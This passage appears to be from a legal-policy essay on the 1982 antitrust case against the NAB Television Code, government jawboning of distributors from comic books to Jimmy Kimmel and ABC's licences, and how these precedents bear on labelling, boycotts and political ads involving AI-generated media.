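Together, these rules allowed an affiliate at most 16 commercials inside an hour-long prime-time programme. Sixteen 30-second commercials would fill eight minutes, but sixteen ten-second commercials would fill less than three. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) concluded that the rules effectively set a 30-second minimum, because a station that sold shorter commercials would run out of permitted slots before it ran out of permitted time.

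### Two products in thirty seconds

Judge Harold Greene ruled on March 3, 1982, without a trial. Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", examining the industry to decide whether the agreement helps or harms competition. Under the per se rule, they condemn some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without weighing their benefits, because those agreements almost always do harm. Greene applied the per se rule only to the limit on products.

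Suppose a small company sells a popular cough drop and wants to introduce a floor polish. It plans a 30-second commercial with 20 seconds for the cough drop and 10 for the polish, and the network charges $100,000 for 30 seconds. Under the Code, the company must either leave out the polish or buy 60 seconds, which might cost $200,000. It cannot avoid this requirement by going to another station, because no single station imposed it. A larger rival that can afford 60 seconds is allowed to advertise several products in that time.

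The prices are invented, but Greene noted that the difference between 30 and 60 seconds could exceed $100,000 on a highly rated programme. The rule made advertisers buy time they did not want, which raised demand and therefore the price. He compared it to an earlier case in which pasta makers had agreed on a recipe that used less durum wheat to lower the price of durum. Both groups had agreed to manipulate a price, although the broadcasters did it by raising demand rather than reducing it.

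The NAB said the rule prevented "clutter", too many separate messages in a row. The judge answered that two products in 30 seconds are no more cluttered than four in 60, which the Code seemed to allow. This was a little unfair. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) reprints the rule, which counted a 60-second commercial for unrelated products as two or more announcements, using up more of the station's permitted slots. This detail would not have saved the rule, because a court that applies the per se rule does not weigh benefits such as reduced clutter.

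### Why the other rules needed a trial

Greene was not sure that the Code's limits on commercial minutes were what held down the supply of advertising time, although they look like an even plainer restriction of supply. An hour has only 60 minutes, the government licensed a limited number of stations, and the FCC expected broadcasters not to fill their schedules with advertising. Without the Code, stations might have sold about the same amount of time at about the same price.

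He suggested that the government could prove its case by showing that stations outside the Code charged less for the same amount of time, and that the NAB could prove its case by showing that those stations ran as many commercials as subscribers did. These doubts did not help the product rule, because a shortage of airtime does not change how much of it an advertiser needs.

The limits on interruptions raised a different problem, because standardising a product can help or harm competition. If two plywood makers adopt the same grades, builders can compare their prices more easily, but the makers can also fix prices more easily. The Code clearly reduced variety. For example, an independent station that wanted to show an hour-long prime-time programme with a single break would have needed seven two-minute commercials to sell its full 14 minutes. Neither side had offered enough evidence about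 the economic effect, so the judge left this question for trial too.

Greene's answers to the NAB's general defences matter more for anyone drafting a shared code today. The NAB argued that the Code was voluntary. Greene replied that price-fixing agreements are voluntary too, and that the NAB enforced the Code, with monitoring and a budget of about $770,000 a year. He accepted that a purely advisory standard might be treated differently if companies neither promised to follow it nor faced a penalty for ignoring it.

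The NAB also argued that the public benefited from fewer commercials. On this point the judge followed a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against engineers who refused to bid against one another on price. The engineers had argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

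A good objection to this reasoning is that viewers got television with a limit on commercials, and the FCC relied on that limit. MacCarthy recounts that in 1974 the FCC decided against writing its own rule on advertising in children's programmes because the Code already had one. But the NAB's documents weakened its claim to be acting for viewers. In 1963 its staff had noted that an 80-second break gave certain broadcasters "better revenue possibilities" than a 70-second one. A court has difficulty judging whether a limit serves the public or profit when the group that sets it also benefits from it.

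### The decree and the end of the Code

The two sides settled before the trial. Under the decree Greene approved on November 23, 1982, the NAB had to cancel all three sets of rules. For ten years it could not adopt similar ones or suggest that stations follow them. Each station remained free to set its own limits, and stations under common ownership could set them together. Broadcasters could also lobby jointly for a law. The Justice Department agreed not to object when the NAB asked an appeals court to erase the March ruling. Greene's opinion therefore has little force as a precedent, though its reasoning is still useful.

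Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, asked the court to keep the limits on advertising to children. Greene sympathised but refused in his November decision, *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982), pointing out that stations could limit advertising on their own and that the FCC could make a rule. Congress set limits in the Children's Television Act of 1990, allowing 10.5 minutes of commercials an hour at weekends, one minute more than the Code, and 12 on weekdays, the same as the Code.

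The government had not challenged the rules on violence, sex, liquor or deceptive advertising, but the NAB dropped the entire Code. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commercials unlimited* (January 11, 1983) urged the industry to find a formal replacement if the enforcement office closed. MacCarthy gives several reasons for the collapse. A court had earlier attacked the NAB's power over programmes in a case about the Family Viewing Hour, a policy of keeping early-evening television suitable for children. Broadcasters had also come to see a code as a threat to their freedom of speech, and the FCC was less inclined to regulate them.

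Greene's emphasis on enforcement probably contributed as well. An advertiser harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times its losses, and a monitoring office with the power to suspend stations would have been useful evidence in such a suit. The taste rules were probably lawful, but by 1983 the NAB had little reason to take the risk.

Hollywood's Production Code had lost its force in a different way. From 1934 the major studios would not release a film without a seal of approval from a central office. They also owned many of the best city cinemas, so a film without a seal had few good places to play. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in *United States v. Paramount Pictures*, an antitrust case about their control of cinemas, and the studios had to sell their cinemas. Independent owners could then show what they liked. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is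 Blue*, a comedy about seduction, without a seal, and it did well. The office went on issuing seals until the industry replaced them with age ratings in 1968, but it could no longer keep a film off most screens.

### A shared label for AI work

Distributors could respond to synthetic media with a new industry code, and the legal risk would depend on what they agreed to do. The lowest risk comes from a common label format, with shared categories for how much AI a work involved and a standard way to attach that information to a file. The record industry has its own label scheme. A common format is close to the plywood example, because listeners could compare services more easily if "AI-generated" meant the same thing on each of them. Each service would still decide whether to recommend, pay for or carry a labelled song.

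The definitions could still cause trouble, because someone has to decide how much AI use requires a label. Established record companies might set the threshold so that a rival's generator requires a label but the tools their own producers use do not. The Supreme Court considered a similar abuse in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential safety code. The Court held that the antitrust laws applied, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law. A label standard would be safer if AI companies and independent musicians helped to write it and anyone could use it.

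Penalties would add antitrust risk. A standards body could reasonably withdraw its label from a service that applied it falsely. But if every major service accepted only labelled files, a service that lost the label would also lose its audience, and the standards body would have power like the NAB's control over access to the networks.

### A joint refusal to carry AI work

Suppose instead that the five largest streaming services agreed not to carry fully AI-generated songs, an arrangement lawyers call a group boycott. Someone who makes lawful AI instrumentals under their own name would lose most of their audience at once, even though they hadn't deceived or copied anyone.

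The services might reply that AI music generators exploit the musicians whose recordings they were trained on. The Supreme Court heard a similar argument in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that also stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Court held that even if copying was wrong, companies could not combine to stop it.

Courts have since become more willing to hear defences. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) the Supreme Court held that a joint refusal to deal is not automatically unlawful and that the per se rule fits best when the group controls something its rivals need to compete. Five streaming services with most of the listeners would be at risk under that test. If a court applied the rule of reason, the services could argue that a flood of synthetic tracks makes streaming worse for everyone, but they would have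 to explain why they needed to act together. Tidal has announced its ban on AI-generated music without waiting for its rivals, so it would be hard to argue that refusing alone puts a service at too great a disadvantage.

An agreement against fraud is much easier to justify. If services share evidence that an account uses automated players, or a list of cloned-voice scams, and each decides for itself how to respond, they are exchanging facts about unlawful conduct. The antitrust risk grows when the group votes on whom to exclude, or when the list expands from fraud to material that members merely dislike.

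### A joint cut in royalties

A shared royalty cut would be the hardest to defend. If three services that each pay about $3 for a thousand plays agreed to pay $1 for AI-generated songs, someone who makes such songs could no longer get a better rate by switching among them. The services would have fixed the price of something they buy, as the pasta makers did with wheat, and a court would probably apply the per se rule.

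The agreement would still set the price, so it would be unlikely to matter that the services kept none of the money. They could fairly cite this as evidence of their motive, since many of them divide a fixed share of their revenue among all the songs played, and paying less for AI songs would mean paying everyone else more. Any one service could adopt the same $1 rate on its own.

Competitors may sometimes agree on a price when the agreement creates something none of them could offer alone. In a 1979 case that Greene discussed, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to blanket licences, which let a broadcaster play millions of songs by thousands of composers for one fee. The services would struggle to use this exception, because a lower rate for AI songs creates no new product.

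Model providers face the same antitrust law. They could probably agree on a common watermark, but agreeing on which lawful prompts to refuse or what to charge would be riskier. The decree against the NAB still let stations with one owner act together, since they were not competitors making an agreement. This suggests that one dominant streaming service can impose a rule on most listeners that several smaller services could not lawfully adopt together.

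### Exemptions and later boycott cases

Congress once gave television the kind of antitrust exemption that Greene said only Congress could grant. When Senator Paul Simon asked the networks in the late 1980s why they had no joint standards on violence, they told him that antitrust law made it risky to meet. The Television Program Improvement Act of 1990 gave the industry three years to jointly develop voluntary guidelines on television violence. The exemption did not cover agreements that resulted in a boycott.

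The broadcasters used this freedom cautiously. The NAB had issued new principles in June 1990, before the Act passed, and said it would neither interpret nor enforce them. In December 1992 ABC, NBC and CBS adopted joint standards on violence, but each network continued to judge its own programmes. The following summer the networks agreed to broadcast warnings to parents before violent programmes. In 1993, when the exemption was about to expire, the Justice Department advised that the industry could continue this cooperation without it.

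The department's advice suggests that a label or an advisory standard for synthetic media would not need an act of Congress. MacCarthy also points out that broadcasters gave up joint enforcement, without which competition can erode a standard and only public criticism holds companies to it. Congress could go further than the 1990 Act and pass an antitrust exemption that allows joint enforcement of AI standards, but it would then be giving private companies collective power over lawful speech.

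Recent antitrust enforcement has focused on boycotts that affect speech. In June 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on conditions. Agencies like these decide where their clients' advertisements appear. The FTC was concerned that agencies had coordinated to keep advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics, and that the merger would make this easier. Its order, which became final that September, bars Omnicom from steering advertising on the basis of political or ideological viewpoints. An individual client may still tell Omnicom to avoid a publisher. The 1982 decree similarly forbade joint limits but protected each station's own choice.

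The order is a settlement, so no court has tested the FTC's theory in that case. It also concerns viewpoint, so a client's list of websites that publish unlabelled AI pictures would not obviously fall under it. An agency's own list of sites that spread AI-generated "misinformation" would come closer to being covered, because people disagree along political lines about what counts as misinformation.

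Shared definitions can become evidence of a boycott. The Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, published common categories of content that advertisers might want to avoid. In August 2024 Elon Musk's social network X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had organised a boycott through the alliance. The federation closed the alliance within days. The federation had described the standards as voluntary, which was also the NAB's defence.

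In 2023 Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, brought a related claim against members of the Trusted News Initiative, including the BBC, Reuters and the Associated Press, alleging that they had worked with online platforms to suppress smaller publishers. In July 2025 the Justice Department filed a statement in the case, arguing that antitrust law protects competition between viewpoints as well as competition on price. Agreeing not to carry a rival's work would bring members of such a group much closer to the conduct the department wants courts to examine than sharing the fact that a video is synthetic.

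## Government pressure through distributors, from comic books to Jimmy Kimmel

Antitrust law limits agreements between distributors to refuse material, but it does much less about a refusal that a government official has asked for. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private company to suppress speech "jawboning". An official who uses it avoids making a rule that a court could strike down, and the public may see only a company's business decision. American officials pressed distributors this way over comic books in 1954, early-evening television in 1974 and the late-night comedian Jimmy Kimmel in 2025.

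### Comic books without a seal

In 1948 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham called for a ban on selling comic books to children under 16, because all the delinquents he had studied read them. This proved little, since most American children read comics. But the campaign against crime and horror comics grew, and many states debated bills to restrict them. None passed, according to History Matters, partly because a 1948 Supreme Court decision had struck down a state law against selling crime literature. Publishers wrote their own code in 1948, but only a third of them subscribed.

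Citizens' groups and religious organisations then pressed news dealers to drop the most violent titles, as PBS recounts. In April 1954 a Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency opened hearings on comics in New York. Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover showing a severed head and asked William Gaines, whose company EC Comics had published it, whether it was in good taste. Gaines said it was, for a horror comic. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays the cover, credits it with turning public opinion against the publishers.

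The subcommittee also asked how such comics reached the newsstand. Newsdealers testified that wholesalers bundled horror comics with magazines such as *Time* and *The Atlantic*, according to the Library of Congress (2022). A newsdealer who disliked EC's comics therefore had trouble refusing them, but a wholesaler could keep them off every newsstand it supplied. Wholesalers earned little from any single ten-cent comic and could lose far more if it brought them trouble with angry parents, a local prosecutor or more senators asking about the bundles.

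Many wholesalers stopped carrying EC's comics within weeks. *Operation Clean Up* (2013) recounts that Gaines himself then called the publishers together and proposed a new association. The others used it to adopt the Comics Code that October. The code banned vampires and werewolves, barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles, and required good to triumph over evil. Reviewers read each comic before printing, and if they approved it, the publisher could put a seal on the cover.

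*Newsstand Period 1922 - 1955*, an online history of the trade, reports that 24 of the 27 publishers joined the association. Dell and Classics Illustrated stayed out and did not suffer, because parents already trusted them. Gaines also stayed out, and wholesalers returned his horror comics, sometimes in unopened bundles. He replaced them with comics on subjects such as medicine and psychoanalysis. Wholesalers resisted those too, until he joined the association and submitted to the Code.

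Reviewers' objections soon went beyond horror. In 1956 EC wanted to reprint "Judgment Day", a science-fiction story against racial segregation, whose last panel shows that the astronaut hero is Black. According to Gaines and his editor, the Code's administrator told them to change the astronaut's race, although the Code forbade attacks on racial groups. Gaines threatened to make the dispute public, printed the story unchanged and gave up comic books. EC survived on *Mad*, which had become a magazine and so fell outside the Code. Comics sales had already been falling, and that decline and the bankruptcy of EC's national distributor also contributed to the collapse of its comic-book business.

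No court ruled on any of this. The subcommittee's 1955 report rejected government censorship but warned that the country would find other means if the industry failed to regulate itself. Vendors generally would not stock a comic without the seal, but the Code had no legal force, as a Pratt Institute library guide points out, so a publisher shut out by wholesalers had no official order to challenge.

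The seal lost its power when retailers found they could sell comics without it. In 1971 a federal health agency asked Marvel for a story warning about drugs. The Code did not mention drugs, but the association refused to approve the story. Marvel published three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* without the seal, and they sold very well. The association loosened the Code that year. Specialist comic shops, which did not care about the seal, later took over much of the trade. Marvel left the system in 2001, and the last publishers gave it up in 2011, after the seal had been on covers for most of six decades, as ComicsAlliance notes.

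### The Family Viewing Hour

In June 1974 the House Appropriations Committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on how it was protecting children from violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, had few formal powers because section 326 of the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes and the First Amendment protects speech from government restriction. One staff proposal recommended emphasising "jaw-boning". Ferguson (1976), the trial judge in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, found that Wiley passed over formal action in favour of something "more quick and more dramatic".

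Wiley told Illinois broadcasters in October that if they did not regulate themselves the government might have to act, "whether you like it or whether I like it". In November he called in the presidents of the three networks. NBC and ABC replied that they already showed family programmes early in the evening. Arthur Taylor of CBS agreed that there was a problem but wanted a rule for the whole industry, because programmes that CBS rejected turned up on competing stations. Wiley then suggested that the FCC might add questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal form.

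The networks owned stations and depended on hundreds of others, all of which needed licences. David Adams, an NBC executive, wrote to NBC's president that a common approach would serve the company better than "driving the matter to regulatory action". Ferguson concluded that Wiley had threatened something he believed to be unconstitutional. The threat still worked on NBC because Adams wanted to avoid the time and trouble, even though he expected NBC to win in the end.

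Early drafts of CBS's policy letter began "Dear Chairman Wiley". On December 18 the *New York Times* reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Taylor called Wiley and told him to stop talking. In that day's draft, CBS addressed the letter instead to the head of the NAB's Television Code review board, so that the proposal would look like self-regulation. Ferguson was not certain that the article caused the change but found the coincidence striking. Meanwhile, Wiley called NBC's president to deny having threatened anyone, and in the same call said that the FCC would open an inquiry if the networks did not agree.

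When the review board met in January 1975, CBS's representative mainly cited the danger of government censorship and said little about children. An NAB executive reported that Wiley wanted the NAB to enforce the policy because the law prevented him from doing so. The NAB adopted the policy that spring. It barred entertainment unsuitable for a general family audience during the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it, 7 to 9 p.m. in the eastern states.

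The rule did not keep any programme off television altogether. That autumn CBS moved *All in the Family*, a comedy about a bigoted working-class father, to 9 p.m., though the network called this an ordinary scheduling decision. According to MacCarthy, most action shows also moved later, and network editors checked the remaining early comedies for sensitive themes and language. The writers of those comedies had no part in the negotiations. Wiley had refused former FCC commissioner Nicholas Johnson's request to let public representatives watch.

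The Writers Guild and Tandem, the company that made *All in the Family*, sued in October 1975, and Ferguson ruled for them a year later. He held that the FCC could make suggestions about programmes but violated the First Amendment when it backed them with threats. It had also evaded the public notice and comment that federal law requires before an agency makes a rule. He held the networks and the NAB liable too, because they had acted as the government's "surrogates" and had taken the decision away from individual stations. A station could still adopt the family hour if it judged for itself, and Ferguson refused to order CBS to move *All in the Family* back. Since the government was immune from damages, only the private companies could owe them for giving in to Wiley's pressure.

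In 1979 an appeals court set aside the judgment. Sneed (1979), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc*, held that the FCC should consider the complaint first. He doubted Ferguson's premise that individual stations alone decide what to broadcast, since the FCC already restricted indecent language. He observed that people call jawboning leadership when they like the results and unprincipled when they don't. He also expected the FCC to be more candid when asked to reflect on its conduct than when defending itself in court, and compared it to a child accused of naughtiness. In 1983 the FCC reviewed the matter and found that its former chairman had coerced nobody.

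Ferguson's ruling does not bind other courts. The appeals court decided only that such complaints against the FCC should go to the FCC first, and it left open whether Wiley had violated the First Amendment. In 1983 the FCC gave its own view that the industry had acted voluntarily, but it did not settle whether it could have imposed a family hour by rule. By then the antitrust suit had already ended the NAB Code. Section 326 is still in force, but the case set no binding precedent on when pressure from an FCC chairman becomes unconstitutional.

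### Jimmy Kimmel's suspension

On September 15, 2025, five days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel said that President Trump's supporters were desperate to portray the suspect as anything other than one of their own. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the remark part of a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. On September 17, he said on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". ABC's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies could find ways to act on Kimmel, or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

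Most ABC stations belong to other companies, which can replace a network programme with their own. Nexstar and Sinclair each ran dozens of ABC stations, and Nexstar needed the FCC's approval for its $6.2 billion purchase of Tegna, another station owner. Within hours of the podcast, Nexstar announced that its ABC stations would drop Kimmel's show, and ABC suspended him indefinitely that evening. Sinclair said it would want an apology and a donation to Kirk's organisation before airing the show again, even if ABC brought Kimmel back.

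The companies gave other reasons. Nexstar called the remarks offensive and said it had decided without talking to the FCC. Disney, ABC's owner, later said it had wanted to avoid inflaming a tense moment. Either explanation may be partly true, since a station owner can dislike a joke and also know that its merger needs FCC approval.

Public pressure reversed the decision faster than any court could have. Viewers cancelled Disney subscriptions, hundreds of entertainers signed a protest letter, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the threat "dangerous as hell". ABC put Kimmel back on the air on September 23. Nexstar and Sinclair kept the show off their stations until the 26th, so people in nearly a quarter of American homes could not watch his return on their local station. More than six million people still watched it on ABC, several times his usual audience, and millions more saw the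 monologue online.

Ferguson wanted to protect speech by leaving decisions to hundreds of independent stations. That protection was weaker in 2025 because two companies made the decision for a large share of ABC's stations, and one of them needed a favour from the regulator.

### The FCC and ABC's licences

The dispute resumed in April 2026. A day after Trump and his wife called for ABC to fire Kimmel over another joke, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for licence renewal within 30 days, though their licences had between two and a half and five years left. According to the complaint, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century until the day before the ABC order. Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, said in a statement that "no amount of capitulation" would protect a media company.

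The FCC denied that the order had anything to do with Kimmel. Its *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) attributed the order to a year-old investigation into whether Disney's diversity policies were discriminatory. The agency said that Disney's answers had been inadequate and that a longstanding rule allows early renewal to help an investigation. It also noted that the stations could stay on the air throughout.

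Few broadcasters believed this. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reported that the NAB's president called the order "unprecedented". Goodman, Lopez and colleagues made the same objection for former FCC officials in *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels* (2026). Patton's *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review* (2026) reported that the stations' communities sent more than 140,000 comments supporting them.

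ABC says the threat changed what it broadcast, and NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists examples. In July ABC decided not to show a presidential address on its main network but streamed it online, which it says it would not otherwise have done. During the speech, Trump called for the FCC to revoke ABC's licences, and Carr said the review would take the decision into account. ABC's lawyers also told the court that Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, had gone to YouTube instead of television. *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. Carr had also been trying to apply equal-time rules, which oblige stations to offer rival candidates similar airtime, to *The View*, which gave the show a further reason for caution.

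ABC sued in August. At an October hearing, its lawyer compared the review to a guillotine, according to PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026). On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review while the case continues. She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and found that Disney had answered every query in the discrimination investigation. "This is not a close case," she wrote. Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026) quotes her as saying that the FCC could not punish broadcasters "for disfavored speech".

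The FCC had argued, much as the networks did in the 1970s, that the case belonged in a different forum. AliKhan rejected this because a retaliatory review does harm before it produces any final order. But her injunction covers only the licence proceedings. ABC had also asked her to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce its editors, and she refused because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared, according to Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). The order would not cover a podcast interview like Carr's in 2025.

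### Persuasion and coercion

Officials may criticise a broadcast and a distributor may agree with them, but the Supreme Court has long treated threats differently. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book wholesaler lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for the young and reminded him that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer called to ask what he had done about them. The wholesaler stopped selling the books, although no court had found them obscene. The Court ruled for the publishers and recognised that they had needed to sue for themselves, because a wholesaler who loses a few titles has little reason to go to court.

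*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) restated the rule that officials can't use a private company to punish speech they couldn't punish themselves. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, urged them after a 2018 school shooting to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

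The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to suppress speech. Courts look at the wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. By most of these factors, Carr's podcast remarks look like a threat. He regulates broadcasters, he offered them a "hard way", and he said what would follow if they did nothing. Courts look at the whole exchange because a company might have acted partly for its own reasons, as an insurer that left the NRA might have.

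Someone who loses a contract or a television slot may prove government coercion and still collect nothing from the official responsible. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not owe damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, is a bigger obstacle. Two states and five social media users alleged that the White House, health officials and the FBI had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The platforms had their own policies against such posts and had begun enforcing them before much of the pressure, so the users could not trace particular removals to the government. They also could not show that officials were likely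 to cause more removals in future.

The cases protect a distributor that sues on its own behalf much better than a speaker whom a distributor has dropped. ABC could point to an order naming its own stations, while a comedian whose show is taken off the air has to prove why the distributor dropped it. James Quello, one of Wiley's fellow commissioners, defended the family hour in a text held by the Quello Center, and said that whether to call such contact "jawboning" or "moral suasion" is highly subjective. After *Murthy*, a speaker's case may end before a court reaches that question.

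### Rejecting a work as "AI"

A rule against undisclosed synthetic media would give an official an excuse that Wiley and Carr lacked. Both had to talk about the content they disliked. An official who tells a podcast host that a recording "looks AI-generated" seems to be reporting a broken rule.

Suppose a comedian uploads an impression of a cabinet minister, performed without software. The minister's office writes to the hosting company that the episode contains a cloned voice, which the host's terms forbid. The letter contains no threat and no mention of the minister's politics. The host, which is waiting for the same government to approve its sale, runs a detector, gets a score of 70%, and removes the episode. The comedian has to prove that he did not use AI, which may require studio recordings he did not keep. If he sues, the host can show that it adopted its rule long before the letter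 and has removed thousands of other recordings under it. The Murthy plaintiffs lost on similar evidence.

An official could use a broad rule on AI against critics without making a false accusation. Many producers now use AI to clean up sound, fill in a background or translate dialogue, so such a rule gives a distributor a true reason to reject much ordinary work. The official could complain only about the critics' work. The Comics Code's reviewers did something similar with "Judgment Day", when they used a power created to stop horror comics against a story about segregation.

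Politicians already use the AI label to dismiss real footage. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. The White House told reporters that a contractor was doing maintenance, but Trump then said that the video was probably AI and that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. News organisations could check the video and keep showing it, but a distributor with a strict AI rule, a detector that gives uncertain results and a pending merger might prefer to take it down.

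But a ban on all contact between officials and distributors would do harm. An election office that finds a cloned voice giving voters the wrong polling date should be able to report it within minutes, and the distributor should listen. The risk comes from secret reports. A distributor could tell the uploader which office complained and whether the removal relied on a provenance mark, a declaration or a detection score. That would give the comedian evidence of the link between complaint and removal, which the Murthy plaintiffs could not prove. It would also reveal when a removal was based on weak evidence, such as a detector score of 70%.

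Some distributors are less exposed to government pressure than others. The FCC licenses television stations but not Spotify or podcast hosts. Those companies still need governments for merger approval and public contracts, though, and refusing any one episode loses them almost no revenue. As with the wholesaler in *Bantam Books*, the distributor with the least to gain from a work will usually drop it first.

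### Pressure on model providers

Governments have pressed model providers as well. In February 2024 users asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. An Indian minister said publicly that the answer broke the law, and Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem. A week later the government advised companies to get its permission before offering undertested models in India, but it withdrew that requirement within two weeks. Google also limited which election questions Gemini would answer, and attributed this to caution. As with Nexstar, outsiders cannot tell how much government pressure influenced the decision.

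Pressure on a provider can also be harder to notice. When a video disappears from YouTube, its maker or a viewer will complain, but someone whose prompt is refused usually just tries something else. If a provider quietly stopped generating satire of one politician, millions of people would lose the option, and few would have a finished work to show a judge.

The reply is weaker for a government that wants to suppress one particular work. An AI provider controls only what its own system makes, so it cannot block a comedian's performance, a leaked recording or a film shot on a phone. A user it refuses can also turn to another provider or an openly shared model. A broadcaster can drop any work it carries, however it was made. A provider also has little opportunity to mislabel human work as AI, because it knows what its own system made.

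The amount of discretion matters as well as who holds it. If a law required providers to mark every file, an official would gain little by pressuring them, because the duty would not depend on a video's subject. If providers could refuse "harmful" or "deceptive" requests, the official would have much more to argue about. Distributors could undo the advantage of a neutral mark by treating it as a reason to refuse work, because they would then be deciding which marked works to let through.

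## AI-generated political advertising on American television

American stations can reject an ordinary commercial for almost any reason, but they cannot reject a candidate's advertisement because of its content, even if it includes an AI-generated video of the candidate's opponent. The 2026 midterm elections tested this rule on a large scale. Campaigns and outside groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, as Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

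### The no-censorship rule

Section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934 requires a station that lets one legally qualified candidate use its airtime to offer rivals the same opportunity, and bars it from censoring what any of them broadcasts. The section protects an ad only if the candidate's own voice or picture appears in it, which is nearly always the case in federal races because candidates must say that they approve the message.

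Another provision requires commercial stations to give federal candidates reasonable access to airtime. Candidates for governor have no such right, so a station could decline to sell time to anyone in that race. Once it sells time to one of them, it has to treat the others equally and can't censor any of their ads.

In *Farmers Union v. WDAY* (1959), the Supreme Court decided whether a station is liable for libel in a candidate's speech. In 1956 A. C. Townley, a candidate for the US Senate in North Dakota, demanded time on the station WDAY to answer his rivals. In his speech he accused the Farmers Union of conspiring to set up a Communist soviet in the state. WDAY broadcast the speech uncut because it believed section 315 required it to, and the Farmers Union sued it for libel.

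Justice Hugo Black, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that a station could not cut a libellous passage from a candidate's speech. He reasoned that libel is hard to judge in the hours before a broadcast, so a nervous station would cut anything doubtful. He concluded that Congress could not have meant to make stations liable for words it had forbidden them to remove. The four dissenters agreed that stations could not censor candidates, but they would have left libel to state law until Congress spoke more clearly. Townley had no immunity as a candidate, and candidates still have none today.

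Even moving a candidate's ad to another time slot can count as censorship. In 1992 Daniel Becker, a congressional candidate in Georgia, ran ads with graphic images of aborted foetuses. The FCC later allowed stations to shift such ads to hours when fewer children were watching. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in 1996, partly because a candidate who fears a late-night slot may tone down the message.

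A station can refuse a candidate's ad in only a few narrow cases. It can do so if airing the ad would violate federal criminal law, and possibly if the ad contains a false emergency alert, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *AI in Political Attack Ads*. The rule against refusing candidates' ads covers over-the-air broadcasters and local cable companies but not cable networks or online services, so CNN could reject Trump campaign commercials that a local station would have had to run.

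### The same deepfake from three buyers

Suppose someone generates a 30-second video in which a Senate candidate named Hale promises to close every rural hospital in her state. She never said it, and the video looks real.

If the campaign of a candidate named Moore buys time for an AI-generated video of his opponent, Hale, and Moore appears at the end to approve it, a local station has to run it. This is true even if Hale's lawyer proves to the station manager that the video is fake. Hale can't win damages from the station. She can sue Moore and his campaign, but a court is unlikely to decide anything before the election.

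If a super PAC tries to buy the time instead, the station may refuse, because super PACs have no right to airtime. (A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate.) The station can also ask the super PAC for evidence, as it would a commercial advertiser. If the station runs the ad, Hale can sue both of them for defamation. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and courts apply the same test to candidates. A station that merely accepted a finished ad will usually be safe, but a letter from Hale's lawyer with a recording of what she actually said makes it much harder for the station to claim it did not know the ad was false.

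A streaming service outside the rule may refuse either version, but it can't claim the immunity that the Supreme Court gave WDAY. Broadcast Law Blog points out that it may be liable even for a candidate's own ad. It might be able to invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for material that others supply. That defence could be weaker for a service whose own sales staff placed the ad than for one that received it through an automated upload page.

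Stations also have a financial reason to accept ads from outside groups, which they are free to refuse. In the weeks before an election, stations must charge candidates their lowest rate, while outside groups pay market rates. A station therefore loses more money by refusing an ad when the buyer is a super PAC.

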